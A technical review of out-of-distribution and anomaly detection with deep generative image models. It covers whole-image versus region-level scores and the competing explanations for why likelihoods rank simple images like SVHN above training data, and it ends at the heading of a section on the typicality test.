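# Local versus global out-of-distribution detection in deep generative models

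## What is being detected, and what "global" and "local" mean

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs from outside the distribution of a model's training data. For images, one approach uses a deep generative model, a neural network that learns the probability distribution of a collection of images and can generate new images from it. Engineers train the model only on normal images, such as scans of healthy patients or photographs of undamaged parts, and then use it to flag abnormal ones. A whole-image (global) score is a single number for how abnormal the image is. A region-level (local) score is a number for each pixel, patch or segment, and together these numbers form a map of where the image is abnormal. A method can be good at detecting abnormal images but bad at locating the abnormal regions, or the reverse.

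### Anomaly scores and thresholds

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies as all points where p⁺(x) ≤ τ. Here p⁺(x) is the true density of normal data, and the threshold τ is low enough that the density of normal data rarely falls below it. Since p⁺ is unknown for images, a detector computes an anomaly score s(x) from a trained model and flags x when s(x) exceeds a threshold. The obvious score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), where the likelihood p(x) is the density the model assigns to the image. This score assumes that abnormal images receive low likelihood, but often they don't (the "likelihood paradox"). Some works, such as *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), score normality instead and flag low values; reversing the sign converts one convention to the other.

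The model is trained without abnormal images because, as Ruff and colleagues explain, labelled anomalies often do not exist, and the few available seldom cover all the ways an image can be abnormal. The threshold can also be set using normal data. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes choosing it on a validation set to meet a desired false positive rate. If 5% of held-out normal images score above the threshold, about 5% of later normal images from the same source will trigger false alarms. Measuring how many abnormal images the detector catches requires testing it on abnormal images.

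Maps work the same way, pixel by pixel. *LACToS* (Hong, Kheirandish and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding abnormal regions with diffusion models, writes the score of pixel j in image x as f(x, j). It collects these scores into a heatmap and thresholds the heatmap to get a mask of the pixels judged abnormal.

Terminology varies. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reserves "OOD detection" mainly for classifiers that must reject unknown classes while still sorting the known ones, and uses "anomaly detection" for tasks that treat all normal data as one group. But it exempts density-based methods from the classification requirement, and for generative models the two terms are nearly interchangeable.

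### Four families of generative model

A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that maps an image x to a vector z = f(x) with the same number of entries. Training shapes f so that the vectors follow a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood then follows exactly from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J_f(x)|

Here J_f(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant measures how much f expands volume around x. In one dimension, f(x) = 2x doubles the length of an interval, so the density at x is twice the density at f(x) and the second term equals log 2. Designers choose layers whose determinants are easy to compute. RealNVP and Glow, two widely used flows, have "coupling layers", which leave part of the input unchanged and use it to compute a shift and a log-scale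 for the rest. The log-determinant of such a layer is the sum of the log-scales.

More recent flows, such as those in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026), stack transformer blocks that output a shift and a scale for each image patch. Researchers usually compare flows in bits per dimension, which *Image Generation Models* (2026) defines as the negative log-likelihood divided by N log 2, where N is the number of pixel values. Lower values are better. On ImageNet photographs at 64×64 pixels, Glow reached 3.81. The transformer flow of *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) beat every earlier model, including one at 3.31. Kirichenko and colleagues' evidence comes from two older designs, RealNVP and Glow.

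A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes an image through a vector z of latent variables, usually much shorter than the image. An encoder network turns x into a distribution q(z|x) over latent vectors, and a decoder network turns each z into a distribution p(x|z) over images. The likelihood is an integral over all possible z, which is intractable for a neural decoder. Training instead maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

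ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x)

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces x well from its encoding. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises encodings that stray from a fixed prior p(z). Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) warn in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood can be large. This gap also varies from image to image, so the ELBO may rank images differently from the likelihood.

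Autoregressive models fix an order for the pixels, normally row by row, and predict each pixel from those before it:

log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

PixelCNN, a convolutional network, is a well-known autoregressive model. Its log-likelihood is exact and is already a sum with one term per pixel, although each term is conditioned only on pixels above and to the left. Generating an image is slow because the model produces the pixels one at a time.

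Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise to images at many strengths, which gives a series of increasingly blurred densities p_t, and a network learns the score function of each one, s_t(x) = ∇ₓ log p_t(x). This gradient has one entry per pixel value and points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. Despite its name, the score function is not an anomaly score. It is useful because taking the gradient of the log-density removes the normalizing constant. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates this with energy-based models, which define a density as exp(−E(x))/Z, where a network computes the energy E and the constant Z is intractable. Their score function is −∇E(x), which does not contain Z.

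To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps that the score function guides. A likelihood is available as well, from a differential equation, the probability flow, that carries an image x₀ to noise x_T with velocity v_t:

log p₀(x₀) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·v_t(x_t) dt

This is the flow formula in continuous time, with the divergence ∇·v_t in place of the log-determinant. In practice the result is approximate because the learned score function is inexact, the solver takes finite steps, and the divergence often has to be estimated by random sampling (*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, 2026).

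### Three meanings of "local"

Hong and colleagues use "local" to refer to a region of the image. Their detector searches for a confined abnormal area in an otherwise normal image and outputs a map.

Kirichenko and colleagues use "local" for features that depend only on neighbouring pixels, such as the tendency of adjacent pixels to share a colour, and contrast these with semantic content, meaning the objects a picture shows. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) built an autoregressive model limited to local features. Each pixel depends only on earlier pixels within a fixed distance, which was three rows or columns in their main experiments. The model's samples have plausible texture but no recognisable content. It still reached 2.89 bits per dimension on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, against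 2.78 for a PixelCNN with access to all earlier pixels. Most of what the likelihood measures on such images is therefore local in this sense.

The remaining usage concerns data space, where each image is a point and its neighbourhood consists of slightly altered versions of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the score function a "local vector field" for this reason. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) studies local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move from an image while staying on the surface around which the model concentrates its probability. A point on a circle in the plane has local intrinsic dimension 1, although the plane has two dimensions. The paper relates local intrinsic dimension to how fast the probability inside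 a small ball around the image grows with the ball's radius.

These meanings do not match the division between whole-image and region-level scores. The model of Zhang and colleagues and the dimension estimate of Kamkari and colleagues each produce one number per image, so both are global scores despite their names. The score function is harder to classify because it describes the neighbourhood of a point in data space but also has an entry for every pixel value. One can display the size of those entries as a picture and read it as a map of abnormal regions, but the definition does not guarantee that large entries fall on the abnormal pixels, so this must be tested by experiment. From here on, unqualified "local" refers to a region of the image.

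### Three kinds of abnormality

A semantic anomaly is an image whose content is of the wrong kind although its textures and edges look ordinary. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a dog among cats, and note that a white cat can be closer in pixel values to a white dog than to other cats. A whole-image score must therefore depend on the species and not on the fur. The task is barely defined for a region map, since one could mark the muzzle, the ears or the entire animal, and no choice is clearly correct. *Focus Your Distribution* (2021) reports that a method built to find subtle defects performed worse than specialised whole-image methods on a semantic test with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The paper concludes that the two tasks need different algorithms.

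Confined anomalies are abnormal regions in otherwise normal images. For example, a liver tumour measuring 25×25 pixels in a 256×256 abdominal CT slice covers just under 1% of the image, and a whole-image score has to respond to it despite ordinary differences between patients in the other 99%. Industrial defects can be even smaller. *SuperAD* (2025) mentions plastic contaminants among rice that cover less than 0.1% of the image. A region map has to mark only the tumour, and brightness alone is not enough for this because, as Hong and colleagues note, a dark patch in a CT scan can be normal anatomy in one place and a tumour in another.

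Diffuse changes affect the whole frame, as when sensor noise covers every pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship. To detect them, a whole-image score has to respond to a small change in statistics that repeats everywhere, which is comparatively easy. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detects such changes almost perfectly. A correct region map would be raised evenly across the image, so it would not help locate the change.

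Whether a detector should flag a diffuse change depends on its purpose. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) treat noise and changes of lighting or camera as possible faults in the imaging system and try to detect them. They split an image into a blurred part and the remaining fine detail. They define covariate shift as a change in how the detail depends on the blurred part while the distribution of the blurred part stays the same. This definition fits noise better than dim light, which also alters the blurred part.

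Factory inspection usually calls for the opposite behaviour. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) varies the lighting to test whether defect detectors are robust to it. The training images are all defect-free, while both normal and defective test images may appear under lighting absent from training. Flagging an intact part because it is dimly lit is therefore a false alarm. According to *SuperAD*, the localisation score of MSFlow, a flow-based detector, fell by 51.1% when the lighting varied.

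The field's usual terms do not distinguish anomalies confined to one part of an image from those spread across it. Yang and colleagues divide anomalies into semantic shift and covariate shift, and put industrial defects under covariate shift. Viviers and colleagues use the same term for noise and lighting. A scratch and dim lighting therefore fall into the same category, although only the scratch is confined to one part of the image.

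Some cases don't fit any of these categories. *UniSLAD* (2026) separates structural defects such as dents from "logical" anomalies, in which an object is missing or in the wrong place. A misplaced object can occupy a small area but be abnormal only in relation to the rest of the image. *PUAD* (2024) calls some logical anomalies "unpicturable" because the fault can't be assigned to a specific point on a map. The reference masks for these images mark every area that could be at fault.

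### How researchers measure detection

Image-level AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. It does not depend on a choice of threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A method that produces only an anomaly map must first reduce the map to a single score for the image, and the methods in *BMAD* (2023), a benchmark of medical images, each do this differently.

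Pixel-level AUROC applies the same definition to pixels, usually pooled over all test images. A region therefore counts in proportion to its area.

Average precision summarises the trade-off between precision, the share of flagged pixels that are abnormal, and recall, the share of abnormal pixels that the detector flags. It averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about the proportion of pixels that are abnormal, so about 0.01 if 1% are. Researchers also compute average precision over whole images.

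AUPRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, gives every abnormal region equal weight. The per-region overlap at a given threshold is the fraction of each region that the detector flags, averaged over all regions. If a detector finds all of a 9,900-pixel region and misses all of a 100-pixel one, it has found 99% of the abnormal pixels, but its per-region overlap is 50%. The curve plots this overlap against the false positive rate on normal pixels, usually up to a rate of 30%, and the area is rescaled so that a perfect score is 1. *Uninformed Students* (2019) justifies this limit by arguing that beyond it, a detector flags so much of the normal image that even complete overlap means little. The figure for MSFlow uses a limit of 5%, and AUPRO values with different limits are not comparable.

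## Why whole-image likelihood can rank the wrong images higher

Thresholding the likelihood works only if abnormal images receive lower likelihoods than normal ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this assumption on standard image datasets and found that it often fails, sometimes almost completely. Researchers have since proposed several explanations of this likelihood paradox, but they disagree on whether the models' architecture or the images themselves cause it. The answer affects whether a score for a region would fail in the same way.

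### The experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood of test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.389. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so on average the model ranked house numbers above test images from the dataset it was trained on. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave 2.958 bits per dimension for clothing and 1.833 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Histograms showed that the whole distribution had shifted, so a few outliers could not explain the averages.

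SVHN also scored higher under Glow models trained on ImageNet and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. A PixelCNN and a VAE reversed the same two pairs, CIFAR-10 with SVHN and Fashion-MNIST with MNIST. The effect runs in one direction only: a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the AUROC of the likelihood for two flows:

| Training images | Abnormal images | RealNVP | Glow |
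|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

An AUROC of 0.06 means that a random SVHN image gets a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image 94% of the time. Reversing the sign of the score would correct the rankings in the first three rows but make those in the last two wrong.

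Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single constant colour had even higher likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

The problem persists in newer work. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced the SVHN result for flows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still gives the paradox as the reason generative models perform worse than dedicated discriminative ones. Better density models do not reliably fix it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared RealNVP models of various sizes trained on CelebA and found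 no strong association between a model's quality and its ability to detect CIFAR-10 images. A Diffusion Transformer, a much more recent design, could also fail badly.

### Lower variance around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two terms of the flow's log-likelihood separately. SVHN's latent vectors had a slightly lower density than CIFAR-10's, which is the correct order for detection, but SVHN's larger log-determinants outweighed the difference. To test whether the log-determinant caused the wrong ranking, they trained a "constant-volume" Glow, whose coupling layers shift pixels without scaling them. Every image then has the same log-determinant, but SVHN still received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10.

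For this model they worked out when the reversal should occur. They expanded log p to second order around a point x₀ and averaged the result over the training distribution p* and over another distribution q. If both distributions have mean x₀, the first-order terms vanish:

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

Here ∇² log p is the matrix of second derivatives and Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices. For constant-volume Glow with Gaussian latent variables of variance σ², the right-hand side for SVHN against CIFAR-10 becomes

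(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the red, green and blue channels, and the α terms depend on the network's weights. Because the α terms are squared, they cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and less spread, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, in the paper's phrase. The argument also predicts that reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood, and moving pixel values towards mid-grey did raise likelihoods for both datasets.

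The expansion is crude, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge, and the sign result covers only constant-volume flows. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that the analysis considers the variance of each pixel separately. A small sphere in the hole of a ring has the same centre as the ring and less spread in every direction, but the two shapes do not overlap. Just and Ghosal fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10, and its likelihood separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.0.

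The log-density of a Gaussian is exactly quadratic, with second-derivative matrix −Σ_p*⁻¹, so deviations count most in the directions where the training images barely vary. Images with less variance than the training images at every pixel can still score far lower if they vary more in those directions, for instance in the differences between neighbouring pixels.

Masked autoregressive flows, which compute the shift and scale of each pixel from the pixels before it, also reached 1.0 on this pair. Just and Ghosal built theirs with fully connected networks, whereas Glow and RealNVP use convolutions. Detecting MNIST images with models trained on Fashion-MNIST was harder. The Gaussian scored 0.865, a small masked autoregressive flow 0.918, a larger one 0.735, and the block neural autoregressive flow, a more flexible design, 0.5. Across these four models, in the same order, the average log-likelihood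 of the Fashion-MNIST test images rose from 294 to 613, 1,749 and 1,906. Changing the architecture can therefore remove the paradox on one pair of datasets, but fitting the training images more closely can bring it back on another.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues trace the failure of RealNVP and Glow to what their coupling layers learn. In symbols, each layer leaves one part of its input, x_id, unchanged and transforms the rest, x_change:

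y_id = x_id

y_change = (x_change + t(x_id)) ⊙ exp(s(x_id))

A neural network outputs the shift t and the log-scale s, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A larger s increases the log-determinant term of the log-likelihood. But it also magnifies x_change + t and pushes the latent vector away from zero, which lowers its Gaussian density. The layer can have a large s without this drop in density only if −t is close to x_change, which means the network must predict the hidden pixels accurately from the visible ones.

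In a single layer, a pixel with prediction error r = x_change + t contributes −½r²e²ˢ + s to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The best trade-off between the two terms is eˢ = 1/|r|, which gives −½ − log|r|. Halving the error therefore adds log 2, or one bit. A real layer computes s without access to r, so it can only match the typical size of the error. In this simplified picture, SVHN's advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension corresponds to prediction errors about half as large as those on CIFAR-10.

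A mask determines which pixels the layer hides. RealNVP commonly uses a checkerboard mask, so each hidden pixel has visible pixels on all sides. Adjacent pixels in most images have similar values, so the network can fill in a hidden pixel from its neighbours without information about what the image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on Fashion-MNIST and found that it filled in the hidden pixels of MNIST digits as well as those of clothing. The scale term s was largest in plain backgrounds.

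Hiding larger areas did not solve the problem. With a mask that covers the top or bottom half of the image, a layer can't copy from adjacent pixels. The first layer of such a flow predicted the hidden half poorly, but the second and third reconstructed it almost perfectly, even for digits. The flow was trained on clothing, so it could not have learned to infer half of a digit from the other half. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer encodes information about one half of the image in the other, where the next layer recovers it. They call this co-adaptation.

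They then tried two changes to make these shortcuts harder:

- A "cycle-mask" divides the image into quadrants and transforms each one using only the previous quadrant, so information has to pass through several layers before it returns to where it started. Fashion-MNIST then scored higher than MNIST on average, while CelebA remained slightly below SVHN.
- A bottleneck squeezes the network that computes s and t through a narrow layer with l units. On Fashion-MNIST, l = 100 was enough to put clothing ahead of digits, and l = 50 and l = 10 separated them more widely. On CelebA the ranking improved, but SVHN still scored slightly higher.

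The paper presents these results as histograms and gives no AUROC for the modified flows, so they can't be compared numerically with the standard RealNVP's 0.108 on Fashion-MNIST. It does give AUROCs for a more drastic change, in which Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on 1,792 features from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, instead of on pixels. The AUROC rose from 0.063 to 0.9999 for CelebA against SVHN, and from 0.060 to 0.733 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. There are more than half as many features as pixel values, so high dimension alone is unlikely to cause the failure. However, the classifier learned from labelled photographs, so the flow isn't the only thing that differs in this comparison.

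Flows can separate these datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, but SVHN still received likelihoods similar to CIFAR-10's. They also proved that for any bounded density and any finite set of abnormal images, there is another density with the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on the abnormal ones. Both densities score equally under the maximum likelihood objective, so the architecture and training procedure determine which kind of solution the model learns.

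### Removing the long-range parts of a PixelCNN++

PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, has no coupling layers but shows the same bias. In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) examined its predictions pixel by pixel. For each pixel, the model outputs a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, so the likelihood is high when a narrow peak lies near the true value. A model trained on CIFAR-10 made smaller errors and more confident predictions (narrower peaks) on the abnormal SVHN images than on CIFAR-10 itself.

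Umapathi and colleagues removed parts of the network to find out which dependencies produced this accuracy. The outer layers of PixelCNN++ work at 32×32 and capture relations between nearby pixels, while the inner layers work at coarser resolutions and relate distant parts of the image. Removing the innermost 4×4 block, which the researchers had added, left the log-likelihood of SVHN images almost unchanged but noticeably altered that of CIFAR-10 images. Removing the 8×8 and 16×16 blocks as well lowered the likelihood of SVHN much more. Among the short-cut connections across the network, the outermost mattered most. The high likelihood of SVHN therefore comes mainly from short-range prediction, although the model has also learned some long-range structure specific to its training images.

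A second test changed the images instead of the network, by turning them upside down. This lowered the likelihood of faces under a model trained on CelebA, because the eyes then appeared below the nose, but made almost no difference for traffic signs under the same model. Inversion keeps neighbouring pixels together and changes only the larger arrangement, so the result again suggests that the model applies long-range structure to faces but not to signs.

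Some kinds of model rely on neighbouring pixels more than others. Umapathi and colleagues replaced the 3×3 patch around a pixel with random values, repeated this for each pixel of each test image, and measured the relative fall in log-likelihood. The fall was largest for PixelCNN++, smaller for Glow and smallest for a VAE.

### Image complexity

SVHN and MNIST images are also simpler than CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, define the complexity C(x) of an image as its length after lossless JPEG2000 compression, divided by the number of pixel values. To vary complexity without changing the source of the images, they averaged blocks of pixels in CIFAR-10 images to make them simpler and added noise to make them more complex. They made a second set by averaging random noise over blocks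 of different sizes.

They tested five flows trained on CIFAR-10: Glow, constant-volume Glow, two flows built from residual networks (iResNet and ResFlow), and IDF, a flow with whole-number latent variables. In all five, simpler images had latent vectors of higher density, which for a Gaussian means closer to the origin. In the three flows whose log-determinant can vary, simpler images also had larger log-determinants, so both terms of the likelihood rose together. Since iResNet and ResFlow have no coupling layers, the effect of complexity extends beyond the coupling-layer flows that Kirichenko and colleagues studied.

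Osada and colleagues propose a mechanism in the form of an inequality:

(ε²/L²)(1 − P(B)) ≤ C₁ exp(C(x))

B is a ball of radius ε around the latent vector z = f(x), P(B) is the latent probability inside it, L bounds how much f stretches distances near the image, and C₁ is a constant. For a simple image the right-hand side is small, so either P(B) must be large, which puts z near the origin, or L must be large, which allows a large log-determinant. The first alternative is doubtful because a small ball in thousands of dimensions contains almost no probability wherever it lies, so 1 − P(B) stays close to 1 and the inequality hardly constrains where z lies. The measured relation between complexity and likelihood does not depend on the inequality.

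SVHN's latent vectors lie about 55.4 from the origin, the same distance as CIFAR-10's and the one expected for a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions (√3072), so a typicality test in latent space misses SVHN. Osada and colleagues suggest that SVHN's simplicity draws its vectors inwards and happens to cancel an effect that would otherwise put them further out, but this is a guess about where more complex house numbers would lie.

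Compressed length is also an imperfect guide to likelihood. Umapathi and colleagues computed the log-likelihood of single-colour images under a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. These images all compress to nearly the same length, but their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to 0 depending on the colour. For images with repeating colour patterns, compressed length varied a hundredfold while likelihood changed little. Compressed length did track likelihood well for natural photographs, so the relation is more a property of those images than of likelihood in general.

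### Divergence and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity. Let P be the distribution of normal images, Q that of abnormal ones, and P_θ the model with density p_θ. The average log-likelihood of abnormal images is

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The same holds for P, and subtracting gives the gap between normal and abnormal images:

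E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − KL(P ‖ P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

Detection requires this gap to be positive. The first divergence increases the gap, and it is large when the model matches the abnormal images badly. But if normal images have much higher entropy than abnormal ones, H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative and can outweigh that divergence, even for a perfect model, where KL(P ‖ P_θ) is zero.

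Suppose that P is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, that the model equals P, and that Q is a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. Then KL(Q ‖ P_θ) is 0.318d and H(Q) − H(P) is −0.693d. The gap is their sum, −0.375d, so abnormal points score higher on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to extend this kind of result from averages to individual images. If the difference in log-likelihood between a random abnormal image and a random normal one has mean μ > 0 and variance σ², the abnormal image scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For the Gaussians here, that bound is about 1 − 3.8/d, so the abnormal point scores higher in at least 62% of pairs with 10 dimensions and in more than 99.8% with 3,072.

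The paradox seldom occurs in tabular data. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) attribute this to lower dimension and to weaker correlation between features than between neighbouring pixels. They ran a flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features, and its plain likelihood had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, 0.858. However, their criterion for the paradox is lenient toward the flow. They count a case only if most rival methods beat the flow and each of them does so by more than a set margin, so a single very narrow win rules the case out. On the dataset "yeast", the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but this did not count because the smallest lead over the flow was 0.0002.

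Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy explanation by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy. Under Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC rose steadily as noise was added and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is only two or three of the 256 brightness levels. The result is consistent with the entropy explanation but does not rule out others, because noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours and images harder to compress.

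Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out a limit of this decomposition. If P and Q do not overlap and the model matches P exactly, KL(Q ‖ P_θ) is infinite and abnormal images should have an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. The datasets do seem nearly separate, since Just and Ghosal trained a classifier with only three hidden units that recognised 99.1% of SVHN images and 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Yet trained models give SVHN high likelihoods, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the cause. They also did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate in high dimensions.

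### High density with little probability mass

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images of house numbers, even though it gives them a higher density than its own samples. Kamkari and colleagues explain this by the difference between density and probability. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a region with very little volume can have a very high density and still almost never produce a sample.

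Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The "normal" component has weight 1 − δ and is a flat disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The "abnormal" component has weight δ and is a thin needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. At their centres, the ratio of the needle's density to the disc's is δσ/((1 − δ)ε). With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the needle is about ten times as dense as the disc there but produces only one sample in a thousand. The needle's volume is so small because its local intrinsic dimension is 1, compared with 2 for the disc.

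Simple images have fewer independent ways to vary, so a model can give them high density but too little total probability to generate them. This would also explain why the paradox occurs when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images, but not when they are more complex. If complex images had high density across the many ways they can vary, they would take up substantial probability and the model would generate them.

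To test the idea, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the local dimension at an image by counting the singular values of a flow's Jacobian that were above a threshold. Under a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than clothing but lower dimensions. They then flagged an image if its likelihood was low, or if its likelihood was high and its dimension low. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.063 to 0.936 with a flow and from 0.064 to 0.944 with a diffusion model. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the flow improved only from 0.391 to 0.655. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the ROC curve uses the best pair of thresholds at each false positive rate, and finding that pair requires abnormal images.

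### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Most of these explanations can hold at once. Images with large plain areas have predictable pixels, compress well, and tend to have low entropy and low local dimension. Each explanation therefore predicts that simple images will score high under models trained on complex ones, but not the reverse, so this asymmetry does not favour any of them. Most experiments that simplify images or add noise do not favour any either, because they change all these properties together. Kamkari and colleagues regard their explanation as complementary to that of Kirichenko and colleagues: low dimension allows density to be high in regions that contain little probability, and the architecture's bias towards local patterns explains why real datasets such as SVHN fall in those regions.

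The explanations differ in what should happen when the model changes and the images stay the same. Entropy and compressed length are properties of the images, so by themselves they predict the same failure for every model, which the experiments contradict. SVHN against CIFAR-10 gives an AUROC of 0.06 with RealNVP and 1.0 with a masked autoregressive flow. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, Kamkari and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.085 with a flow and 0.952 with a diffusion model. The entropy decomposition can account for these results because KL(Q ‖ P_θ) depends on the model, but then the difference in entropy no longer predicts whether detection will fail. The local-prediction explanation implies that architecture should matter. The PixelCNN++ ablation supports this explanation most directly, since complexity and entropy don't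 indicate which layers of a network produce the high likelihood.

The two explanations also differ on whether a perfect model could fail. By the entropy argument, it can if normal and abnormal images overlap. Kamkari and colleagues think it plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap at all, in which case the true density of SVHN images under the CIFAR-10 distribution is zero and any trained model that scores them highly is wrong. The model can be accurate almost everywhere and wrong only in a region of tiny volume, so they do not attribute the error to a generally poor fit. More data or a larger network would then do little to correct it, because that region contains so little probability.

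### Consequences for scoring a region

A model can also assign a likelihood to a region R given its surroundings S. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity also applies here, so the average of log p(x_R | x_S) over abnormal images equals minus a divergence minus the entropy of the region given its surroundings. A region likelihood can therefore show the same paradox as a whole-image likelihood, with a smooth, predictable abnormal region scoring as more normal than healthy tissue. A scratch with sharp edges should score low, but a fluid-filled cyst, or a missing part that leaves plain background behind, may score high. An intact but intricate texture may cause a false alarm. A region's raw likelihood therefore needs to be compared with what is usual at that location or for that kind of texture.

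Scoring regions does keep a small anomaly from being averaged away across the whole image. Even if the 25×25 tumour in the earlier 256×256 CT slice adds one bit at every pixel it covers, the whole-image figure rises by less than 0.01 bits per dimension. That is smaller than the average difference between CIFAR-10 training and test images under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, which was 0.078. Regions also have fewer dimensions than whole images, which made a reversal less certain in the Gaussian example above but also means that a small region gives less evidence in either direction.

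In flows, co-adaptation moves information from one part of the image to another, so a large log-scale term in the likelihood at one pixel may reflect content elsewhere. In practice, the terms still correspond closely to the places where they appear. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the latent variables for a central 10×10 square with random values and inverted the flow, the rest of the image stayed almost the same.

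The local-dimension explanation is harder to apply to small anomalies. Kamkari and colleagues count directions of variation over the whole image, and a smooth tumour of 625 pixels could remove at most 625 of a possible 65,536 directions. A regional version would have to count only the directions that change the region and compare that count with the count for normal tissue in the same place.

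## Whole-image scores that correct the likelihood

Since 2019, researchers have built better whole-image scores by using more information from a trained generative model than a single likelihood. Some flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Others subtract a second likelihood that reflects how simple the image is, and a method from 2026 examines the latent vector instead. Several raise the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from about 0.1 to above 0.9. But each relies on an assumption about the abnormal images, and some do worse than plain likelihood when that assumption is wrong.

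### The typicality test

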